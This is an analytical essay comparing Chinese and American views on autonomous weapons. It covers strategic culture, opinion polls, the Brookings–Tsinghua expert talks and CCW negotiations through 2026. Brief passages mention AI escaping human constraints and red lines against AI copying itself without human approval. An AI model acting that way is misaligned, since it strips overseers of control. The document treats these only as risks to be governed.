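Huiyun Feng's *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007) examines two of the wars that Stevens uses, those of 1962 and 1979, along with the Korean War, and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Feng studied the leaders' beliefs through their words, using a method called Verbs in Context. The researcher sorts the verbs in a leader's statements into cooperative ones, such as promising, supporting and rewarding, and hostile ones, such as threatening, opposing and punishing, and notes whether the leader is describing himself or somebody else. The totals give scores for how hostile the leader thinks the world is and how he prefers to act in it, which together make up his "operational code".

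From these scores and the history of the three wars, Feng concludes that China's leaders followed a defensive strategic culture. Unlike some American theorists, she does not expect a rising China to seek domination. Her method has an important advantage over Johnston's because she studies the people who made the decisions rather than books they may have read. It can also detect differences between leaders and changes in one leader over time.

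The method's weakness is that it depends on what leaders say, and Chinese leaders nearly always say they are defending themselves. In *China and Strategic Culture* (2002), Andrew Scobell, then an analyst at the US Army War College, argues that most of them mean it. He describes a "cult of defence" in which China's elite sincerely believes that its civilisation is uniquely peaceful, has never sought expansion and fights only when attacked. It also believes that any war China fights is just, that threats surround the country, that national unity allows no compromise and that active defence may include striking first. In his account, these leaders see themselves as peaceful but are quicker to fight, because they see every use of force as a last resort.

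Scobell cites a Chinese military historian who says that China fought between 3,700 and 4,000 wars under the dynasties, and that virtually all were civil wars or wars of unification. Under this classification, any successful Chinese war of conquest counts as a war of unification, because the conquered land is now part of China.

If Scobell is right, a leader who believed in the cult of defense would describe others as threatening and himself as reluctant, and Feng's method would score him as defensive even as he ordered an invasion. Feng's results and Scobell's may therefore describe the same people. The two scholars disagree about what to call an attack that the leader who ordered it sincerely considers defensive. An Indian soldier in 1962 would have agreed with Scobell, but predicting China's next war requires knowing what its leaders think as well as what they do.

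Scobell does not establish that Chinese leaders' belief that they use force defensively makes war more likely. Most of his evidence is published statements, which are a doubtful guide to sincerity. He says it is rare to find a Chinese leader who holds none of these beliefs, so he has no unbelievers whose decisions he could compare. He also admits that most governments think they use force defensively, but argues that the belief is especially firm in China. He would need to measure it the same way in other countries to show this. Ford (2016), in *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, similarly argues that the Confucian tradition lets Beijing present almost any use of force as defensive, while calculations of drawbacks and opportunities shape what it does. Christopher Ford later served as a senior State Department official, and Scobell wrote for the American army, so neither was a neutral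 observer of China's self-image.

Johnston now warns American officials against "maximum difference imaging", the assumption that a rival must think in the opposite way. Americans imagine that the Chinese are masters of deception and the long view, while Chinese writers imagine that Americans seek hegemony and that the Chinese are naturally peaceful. He advises against speaking of "Chinese strategic culture" at all, because a country may have several strategic cultures, and the dominant one may resemble one's own.

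### Two American decisions

On October 20, 1962, the day China attacked India, John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade in response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers had at first wanted to bomb the missile sites without warning. George Ball of the State Department compared this to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the other advisers that a surprise attack was not in the American tradition. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later said this argument had changed his mind.

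The discussions were secret, so nobody was speaking for the public, and the president taped many of them. They give better evidence of a norm's influence than any proclamation by a Ming emperor. But the president had other reasons to prefer a blockade. His air force could not promise to destroy all the missiles, and bombing them would have killed Russians and might have started a nuclear war. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison with Pearl Harbor was silly. Robert Kennedy himself had asked on the first day of the crisis whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext for invading. The moral argument probably helped persuade the president to choose a blockade, which was also the more prudent option.

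Just war arguments had much less effect on the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. America's Catholic bishops told George W. Bush in September 2002 that they saw no justification for a pre-emptive attack, and in March the Pope sent a cardinal to the White House to argue against it. Bush used the tradition's terms in his State of the Union address in January 2003, saying that if war was "forced upon us" the United States would fight "in a just cause and by just means". The speech fits Scobell's description of a cult of defence, because Iraq had not attacked the United States and the weapons that were supposed to make it a threat did not exist.

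The phrase "just means" had more substance. Military lawyers reviewed targets, and commanders needed the approval of the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike they expected to kill more than thirty civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them. The rule may still have saved lives, because it gave planners a reason to choose a smaller bomb or a later hour so that they wouldn't need his approval. The approvals are also a warning about human control, since an official who never refuses a request adds little to the checks his subordinates have already made.

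These two American decisions and China's three border wars are too few to represent either country's history. They do suggest that in both Washington and Beijing, norms of restraint have mattered most when a leader already had doubts about attacking. The main difference is that historians can listen to Kennedy's advisers arguing about whether an attack would be right, but have no comparable recordings of Mao in October 1962 or Deng Xiaoping in 1979.

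### From wars to weapons

Almost all of these studies examine when states go to war. A limit on autonomous weapons would govern what an army buys and how it fights, and a state that is quick to fight may still keep such a limit. In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought at night in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas, and twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died. Both sides had rifles, but even as their comrades were being killed they fought with clubs, rods and stones, largely because a 1996 agreement forbids either army to open fire within two kilometres of the line between them. A dataset of armed clashes would record this as a failure of restraint, even though neither side used its rifles.

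The correlation between strength and attack also cannot show whether ideals prevented some wars. Suppose a dynasty attacks its neighbours in six of the ten years when it is strong and in one of the ten years when it is weak. Its aggression clearly follows its power, but without its ideals it might have attacked in nine of the strong years, in which case the ideals prevented three wars. Detecting that effect would require comparing equally strong rulers who held different ideals. The quiet years Johnston identified in the early Ming are the closest anyone has come to such a comparison.

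The correlation gives a reason for concern about timing. Officials who reasoned as Johnston's memorial writers did would treat limits on military AI as what Rawls called a *modus vivendi*, an agreement that lasts only while it suits each side's interests. Structural realists would expect the same of Americans.

Scobell's argument also exposes a weakness in Yuan Yi's proposed promise not to use highly automated weapons offensively. A government that calls its invasion of Vietnam a counterattack could break the promise without realising it, as could one that believed Iraq had forced it to fight.

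## What publics and experts in both countries say when asked

Pollsters can ask Chinese and American citizens the same question in the same week, which allows a more even comparison than the surviving records of their leaders' wars. The weakness of polls is that respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, so someone can say that machines should never kill without having to lose a battle over it.

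### Polls on autonomous weapons

In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. In China 60% opposed it and 32% supported it, while in the United States 52% opposed it and 24% supported it, according to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019). Ipsos repeated the poll two years later in 28 countries and asked opponents for their reasons. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 66% of opponents thought the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% worried about accountability, 42% about technical failures and 24% about legality.

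The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both polls. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) notes that the organization co-founded the campaign. The question also mentioned that the UN was reviewing the weapons' legal and moral implications, which may have led respondents to think of moral objections.

A newer survey had different results. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), and rated their agreement with various statements on a similar scale. The table gives some of the averages, and the midpoint is 4.

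| Use or statement | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.50 | 5.22 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 4.85 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| An AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 4.31 |
| Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 5.49 | 6.05 |
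| Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | 4.98 | 5.15 |

Chinese respondents were more accepting than Americans of all six uses, and objected less to autonomous killing in principle. But both publics liked the autonomous system least. Average acceptance was lower for AI that carries out attacks than for AI that suggests them, by 0.42 points in China and 0.52 in the United States.

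The Chinese average is the same for the autonomous defence system and for the statement that such weapons are morally unacceptable. Some respondents must have agreed with both, perhaps because they made an exception for defence, as a Mohist would. The question described a defensive system, while the statement covers every use. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition.

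Across the nine countries they surveyed, the best predictor of support for the autonomous system was believing that AI benefits society. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had an effect about a quarter as large. Chinese respondents were more optimistic about AI in general (5.24 against 4.55 in the United States), so their greater support for military AI may reflect their view of technology more than their view of war. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so two Americans picked at random are likely to differ far more than the average American and the average Chinese respondent do.

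American opinion on AI weapons also depends on what rivals are doing. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts and 39% supported it, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. If Chinese citizens react the same way, neither public would do much to stop an arms race that both dislike.

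### Why people object

People who oppose autonomous weapons may choose "crosses a moral line" from a list of reasons even if their opposition has another cause. Experiments can check this by giving random groups of people different information and comparing their answers. In a large American experiment, support for autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than weapons with human operators. The experiment found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more likely to oppose them.

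Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, extended this work to China, Germany, Brazil and the United States. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

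This is the best evidence so far that the two publics reach the same judgment for the same reason. That reason is distinction, the need to tell civilians from combatants, and it will count for less against these weapons as machines get better at it. Respondents' views also did not depend on the type of enemy, which suggests that ordinary people do not find these weapons more acceptable against the wicked, as Lü Buwei's scholars might have.

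AI specialists have been more hostile to lethal autonomous weapons than the public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in 2021, measured machine-learning researchers' attitudes to work on these weapons from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average was −1.30. Researchers with first degrees from China averaged −0.89, and those with first degrees from the United States averaged −1.24. With only 41 and 65 people in the two groups, chance could easily explain the gap.

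Both publics want a person in charge, but that person may not exercise much control. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked adults in nine countries, including China and the United States, to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew most were better at judging when to follow it. A soldier with brief training may therefore approve a machine's proposals too readily.

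### Attacking democracies, civilians and cities

Mark Bell and Kai Quek (2018) ran a Chinese version of an experiment that had shown Americans and Britons to be less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. Chinese respondents showed the same reluctance, which undermines the idea that only citizens of democracies feel it. The result also raises doubts about whether such feelings keep the peace, since China's leaders do not have to win elections.

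*Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* describes two online experiments, the first in June 2022, designed to separate practical reasons for supporting force from moral ones. Reminding Chinese respondents of the invasion modestly raised their support for using force, including against Taiwan, but information about the West's military response reduced that effect. This suggests that at least some respondents judged war partly on practical grounds.

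Americans are just as practical. *Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged their use mainly by military effect. Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill two million civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers, and a clear majority approved of the strike. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the study and found that most Americans nonetheless believed that targeting civilians is wrong, so many people seem to accept this norm but set it aside when their own soldiers are at risk.

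Some scholars expected China to be different. Foreign Policy's *China's Nuclear Taboo Isn't as Strong as It Seems* traces this expectation to the belief that Confucian culture inclines the Chinese to moderation in war, which John Fairbank, an American historian of China, put forward in 1974. A 2024 experiment in mainland China tested this belief by asking people whether they themselves favoured using nuclear weapons and, separately, whether they would support their leaders' decision to use them. Many who disliked the idea would still have supported the decision.

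Separating the two questions is an improvement, because a poll that asks only what people prefer overstates how much they would resist. Similarly, American support for invading Iraq rose to about seven in ten once the invasion had begun.

No experiment seems to have tested a scenario like the one about Iran on comparable samples in both countries, so it is unknown whether Chinese citizens would be more or less willing than Americans to accept foreign civilian deaths to save their own soldiers. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy publishes surveys of Chinese views on international security, but these mostly cover other countries and China's place in the world, not how armies should fight.

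### How far to trust the answers

Chinese respondents may hide what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested this with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half the respondents see a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Over 90% of Chinese people say they support the Communist Party when pollsters ask directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was between 50% and 70%.

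The effect of caution on answers about weapons is harder to predict. Beijing officially favours human control and some kind of ban, so cautious respondents might say they oppose lethal autonomous weapons. But one of the 2026 questions describes "the military" using AI, and cautious respondents might approve if they took this to mean China's own army. So caution alone could produce both the opposition of 2018 and the approval of 2026.

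The polling samples are also narrow. Ipsos warns in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) that its Chinese respondents are more urban, more educated or richer than the general population. Villagers, who have long supplied many of the army's recruits, are mostly missing from the samples.

Translation also complicates comparison between the countries. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German, and Ipsos translated it into English and then from English into Chinese. The English statement that military force "is never justified" lost its "never" in Chinese and became roughly "using force is unreasonable". Chinese respondents agreed with it more than Americans did (4.00 against 3.70), although they also agreed more that war is sometimes necessary (5.54 against 5.04). They gave an average of 5.04 to a statement that AI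 helps political parties communicate with voters, even though China has no competitive national elections. Part of the difference between the countries may therefore come from Chinese respondents being readier to agree with survey statements in general. Jungherr and colleagues advise readers to treat the national averages as approximate.

Even accurate polls would be a weak guide to policy. Schwartz (2024) notes that scholars disagree about how far public opinion restrains leaders from using nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) gives some evidence that public support made British members of parliament and American and British government employees more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with Chinese officials. Beijing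 watches public opinion closely but also shapes it through censorship and state media, so a poll may partly measure what the government has been telling people.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Experts who advise the two governments are closer to decisions than the public is. The best-documented talks between them began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua centre met to discuss AI and national security. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the Americans, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese. Such meetings are called track two diplomacy because the participants are not serving officials, though many used to be. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds of the Brookings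 and Tsinghua talks by June 2026.

Participants in the talks described their methods at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (January 2025). They published nothing for the first few years and used dinners to get to know one another. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos, including one on the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought these memos had the most effect. If the Americans believe that the Chinese do not understand the technology's faults, they expect the Chinese to rush and have a reason to cut corners themselves. The memos showed each side that the other knew about the dangers.

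Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave the group imaginary crises to work through. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later the participants played games in mixed teams. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and the differences between their choices showed what each side feared most.

The group also had difficulty with terminology, and spent years on a glossary of AI terms, which it published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on it, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it looked for a common definition and also mapped how each country's technological tradition and security culture shaped its understanding of the term. Such a glossary can be useful because it records disagreements that the two governments' matching statements about human control leave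 out.

### What they agreed on

*The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels's introduction to essays by Allen and Fu, describes the two sides as agreeing on questions more than on limits. They wanted to settle which data and targets should be off limits, how to keep responses proportionate, and how to ensure that human commanders stay in the loop. By "proportionate" they mainly meant avoiding escalation rather than limiting harm to civilians.

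Fu thought the world was unlikely to agree on a total ban on AI weapons and that making the weapons comply with existing international law would be more practical. This view is close to the American position. The participants agreed most clearly that people should keep control of nuclear launch decisions.

Chinese and American experts disagreed about how soon AI might match human abilities in general. The Chinese were mostly more sceptical, although Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre said that experts in China also argue fiercely about this. Schneider said that China had been less open than the United States, which had published policies on military AI, and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. By 2026 Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua fellow, was recommending that the two governments build on principles they already shared and not rush into substantive military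 talks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

Joe Biden and Xi endorsed the agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, which Colin Kahl, who by then led the American team, mentioned with pride. It is less clear that the talks caused the endorsement. The Biden administration had already promised in 2022, while Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy, to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The talks more plausibly helped by showing each government that the other could accept the idea. They had some access to both governments, because people like Kahl move in and out of government and the Tsinghua centre does commissioned research for China's foreign ministry. No comparable result has followed on autonomous weapons, which Xiao says both teams considered most important.

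### Accidents more than ethics

The participants mostly cited the danger of accidents and escalation. Meserole feared an arms race that would lead to a war neither side wanted. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cybersecurity, recalled that in the games nobody wanted things to get out of control. In the 2026 collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes at length about shorter decision times, misjudgement and nuclear stability, and mentions humanitarian tragedy only in passing. They cited law less often. Fu appealed to it directly, and Xiao listed compliance with international law among the subjects the experts had explored.

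Ethics got less attention. Fu wanted to prohibit systems that have no sense of responsibility and to limit collateral damage. The most openly moral speech at the January 2025 event came from the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks. He called for a rule of "no harm to citizens" and said that killing them deliberately was murder. No speaker mentioned Mencius or Aquinas, and only Dong brought in Chinese tradition, to explain why Chinese experts see intelligence as something that grows out of experience.

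The format of the talks partly explains this. Schneider chose accidents as the topic because neither country wants them, so participants could discuss them without accusing each other. A scenario where a weapon works perfectly and kills soldiers who are trying to surrender would have forced them to talk about right and wrong. The transcripts and essays also show only what participants were prepared to say in public.

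Still, the experts' agreement has a different basis from the agreement in the classical texts. Experts in both countries reach the same verdict on nuclear launches because they share an interest in survival. Their agreement is closer to Rawls's *modus vivendi* than to an overlapping consensus, though it is unusually stable because neither country can expect to stop fearing nuclear war. The shared interest is weaker when the weapon is a drone that selects a single tank.

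Other unofficial talks have taken the same direction. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed red lines for AI, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction, but none for conventional weapons that choose their own targets.

### A study that would supply the missing evidence

There is little direct evidence on whether Chinese and Americans share norms of war, and not only similar attitudes to AI. A joint experiment could provide more. Respondents in both countries would read about an autonomous weapon used in a war. Researchers would randomly vary whether the weapon made more or fewer mistakes than soldiers, whether the respondents' own army or the rival's was using it, and whether requiring human approval would lead to the deaths of some of their own soldiers. Respondents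 would then say whether the army should require human approval. A list experiment could estimate how many Chinese respondents were hiding their views, and bilingual speakers could test the translation.

If people still supported human approval when the weapon was accurate and approval had significant drawbacks, they would hold a norm that better engineering could not remove. If that support disappeared in both countries once the weapon became accurate, people in both would share a concern for civilians but would not object to machines as such. If people demanded human approval only from the rival's army, they would be objecting to the rival.

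Such a study would need roughly 6,300 people in each country, about six times the size of the 2026 samples, to reliably detect that a piece of information changes support by five percentage points more in one country than in the other. Researchers should also question retired officers, whose views are closer to those of the people who write the rules. Brookings and Tsinghua already know many of these officers and could try the same scenarios in their next round of talks.

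## What the two governments have said and agreed

Retired officials can try out an idea at a dialogue without committing their countries to it, but serving diplomats have to choose their words more carefully. A small change in a diplomat's wording may show what the government refuses to give up. China and the United States have stated their positions on military AI mainly at the UN, at a series of summits on its responsible use, and after meetings between their presidents.

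### A ban on use alone

On April 13, 2018, China's delegation to the CCW's expert group said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, rejected a ban. But *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania 2018) reports that the Chinese delegates stressed that their ban would cover only use, which would leave China free to develop, build and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

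A ban on using a weapon can be a real limit even if countries may still build it. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while building several hundred of them, and the promise would matter in a crisis if China kept it. But other countries cannot check compliance with such a ban until somebody has fired, and an army that keeps the weapons in locked storage can break the ban by giving an order.

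Kania also noted that China's position kept changing. In December 2016, China supported a binding protocol, comparing it to the CCW's existing ban on blinding lasers. In a paper released days before the April 2018 announcement, it did not repeat that support and called only for "full consideration" of general legal norms. Kania suspects that China may have wanted room to build the weapons while putting pressure on democracies, whose armies are more exposed to public opinion. That is a reasonable guess, but the documents are equally consistent with a divided government.

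### Five marks of an unacceptable weapon

The April 2018 paper also listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same five to define "unacceptable" weapons, which a treaty would prohibit.

China considers a weapon lethal if it carries enough explosive or has some other sufficient means of killing. This definition excludes unarmed scouting drones and headquarters software that picks targets for other weapons, although that software may in effect determine who dies.

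Autonomy means that nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon "during the entire process of executing a task". The word "entire" makes this definition very narrow. A drone would not meet it if an operator corrected its course once in the first hour of a task, even if the drone then hunted alone for eleven more hours.

The weapon must also be impossible to stop once it has started. A weapon with a working off switch, or a radio link for calling it back, is not banned.

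Indiscriminate killing means that the machine kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. Software that looks for tanks, or for men who match a profile, distinguishes between targets, even if it often misidentifies them.

Evolution means the weapon learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Armies have good reason to freeze a weapon's software before they issue it, because they cannot rely on tests of a machine that keeps changing.

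China would ban only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The table applies these characteristics to the harbour guns and drone swarm from the earlier comparison, a version of the swarm that keeps learning in flight, and an ordinary landmine.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control throughout | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
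| Harbour guns with an officer on duty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Swarm that hunts for twelve hours out of contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Swarm that also learns in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The ban would cover none of them. A landmine comes as close to being banned as a swarm that changes its own behaviour over a town. China also says that the basic characteristics are "not limited to" these five. Because the ban covers only weapons that have every characteristic, adding more would narrow it.

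A protocol on China's model would ban only weapons that kill indiscriminately, and the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a military target. The protocol would therefore prohibit a small part of what is already unlawful. Although the two governments have disagreed for years about whether to adopt a treaty, China's model would leave armies almost as free as the American policy of relying on existing law does.

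Other governments also wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but with an easier test for prohibition. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes a proposal to ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Leaving the landmine aside, this ban might cover both swarms. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), finds that at the end of the 2025 sessions China still required a weapon to have all five marks before banning it. He adds that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants can still fall outside China's ban.

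Chinese delegates dispute that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed some of them and found that they expected weapons with no human oversight at all to become a reality soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. They have a point about where the technology is heading, and the *Qiushi* essay on AI escaping human constraints describes the danger of machines that learn and cannot be called back. But a weapon nobody can stop is dangerous whether or not it learns, so the delegates' worry would justify banning weapons that have either trait.

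### Weapons in neither category

China's description of an "acceptable" weapon is much more demanding than its ban. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it is "always under human control", people can suspend it "at any time", and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The drone swarm out of contact does not meet this description, because nobody can call it off, and the ban does not cover it either. It therefore belongs to neither of the two categories into which China proposed to divide all autonomous weapons. The same is true of any drone that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link. These are the weapons that the two armies are most likely to want to keep unrestricted.

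China's description would heavily burden its own army if China treated it as a rule, but China has kept the wording loose enough to avoid that. China says countries should decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation", taking account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' earlier *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is similar. It says that weapons "must be under human control", but only that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people can suspend them.

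The 2021 paper begins with relations between powers. It asks major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and opposes using AI to start wars or pursue hegemony. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. It then turns to law, ethics and civilian casualties. This order is similar to the approach of Chinese diplomats in the 1970s, who judged a weapon partly by the kind of war it served.

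These demands would bind the two countries unequally. An appeal not to seek absolute advantage would mainly restrict the country that is ahead. Because Beijing counts Taiwan as its own territory, it could say that an American force using AI to defend the island violated Chinese sovereignty, but that its own attack did not violate any country's sovereignty.

### The American case for existing law

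American diplomats argue that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons and that governments should agree on how to follow it. In 2022 the United States proposed "principles and good practices" with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 2023 the United States issued a voluntary political declaration on responsible military AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed but China has not.

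The position has some merit. The existing rules cover every weapon, including those not yet invented, whereas a definition like China's, with its five marks, can exempt almost all of them. Good practice on testing and training may also prevent more accidents than a treaty that armies evade.

But the existing rules address people. A commander must judge whether he expects excessive harm to civilians, and the rule does not specify when he must do so if a machine chooses the target hours after launch. According to Jurist, a legal news service, most governments at the November 2026 conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States accepted in September that the expert group still had to work out how the rules apply. So it disagrees with most other countries partly about whether the answer should be legally binding.

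### Votes and summits

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons since 2023. Outside the UN, governments have met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands started and later held with South Korea and Spain.

| Occasion | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague summit, February 2023: call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| General Assembly, December 2023: request for a report on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
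| Seoul summit, September 2024: "Blueprint for Action" | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly's First Committee, November 2025: complete the elements of an instrument | Against | Abstained |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026: declaration of principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In The Hague, both countries endorsed a call to action that committed them to very little. In Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a more specific document, but China, which sent a delegation, did not endorse it. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command.

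The United States changed its vote partly because its government changed. Joe Biden's administration supported the 2023 resolution, and Donald Trump's opposed the one in 2025. The 2025 resolution was also harder to support, because it sought to finish the groundwork for a treaty, while the 2023 resolution requested a report. The Lieber Institute article records that the 2025 resolution still won 156 votes in committee, with Russia joining the United States in voting against it.

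China's abstentions are harder to reconcile with its words. In October 2025, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but said governments should first seek consensus on how to characterise the weapons and on the scope of regulation. Days later the committee voted on a resolution to complete the preparatory work, and China abstained. China's usual reason for keeping away from other forums is that the CCW is the right place for the subject. Its *Working paper* (2025) repeated this view that month in a submission to the CCW, where China, like every other member, has a veto.

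### Geneva in September

The CCW's expert group finished a three-year task on September 4, 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings. It had to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quoted a senior diplomat who said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries to back its view of the draft.

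Xinhua later summarised a Washington Post investigation into the last day of bargaining. According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats pressed for deletions from the draft. They removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. They also removed a reference to ethical considerations in the weapons' use. The UN turned its cameras off for one closed meeting, and civil society observers left the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

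The Post also noted that the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones, so the American diplomats were not simply protecting existing military practice. They may have objected to letting other countries hold the United States to its own rules, or expected those rules to change, since the directive was being revised.

*Xinhua*'s headline was about the United States and Russia weakening safety clauses, and its report does not mention what China's delegation did. Chinese diplomats did not block the shortened text, which the group adopted by consensus. A week later, China welcomed it at a meeting to prepare the November conference. Governments at that meeting held different views of the text, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

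Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of the ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. The American delegate called the report a success that everybody should be proud of and praised its paragraphs on "control and human judgment".

The group's pairing of "judgment" and "control" is a compromise. American officials have long preferred "judgment", which a person can exercise before launch, while Chinese officials prefer "control", which implies that someone is still in charge afterwards. According to Italy's delegate, people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", so an officer who set a swarm's instructions the day before could claim to have exercised both.

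### Geneva in November

Before the CCW's review conference began on November 16, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

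*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The majority then gave way step by step. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

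The conference therefore agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this, and that governments will decide afterwards whether the result binds them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

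Diplomats fought hard over the verb "elaborate", but it does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a UN resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted a binding one five years later. The choice of the noun "instrument" did the lasting damage, because it can mean either a treaty or non-binding guidance, and any of the CCW's 128 members can now insist on guidance.

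Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which wanted a treaty. In his headline he blames the United States and Russia equally, but in describing the last night he attributes the decisive objections to Russia and says much less about what the Americans did. *Jurist* reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms. This is milder opposition, but the United States did not need to do more while Russia was refusing everything else.

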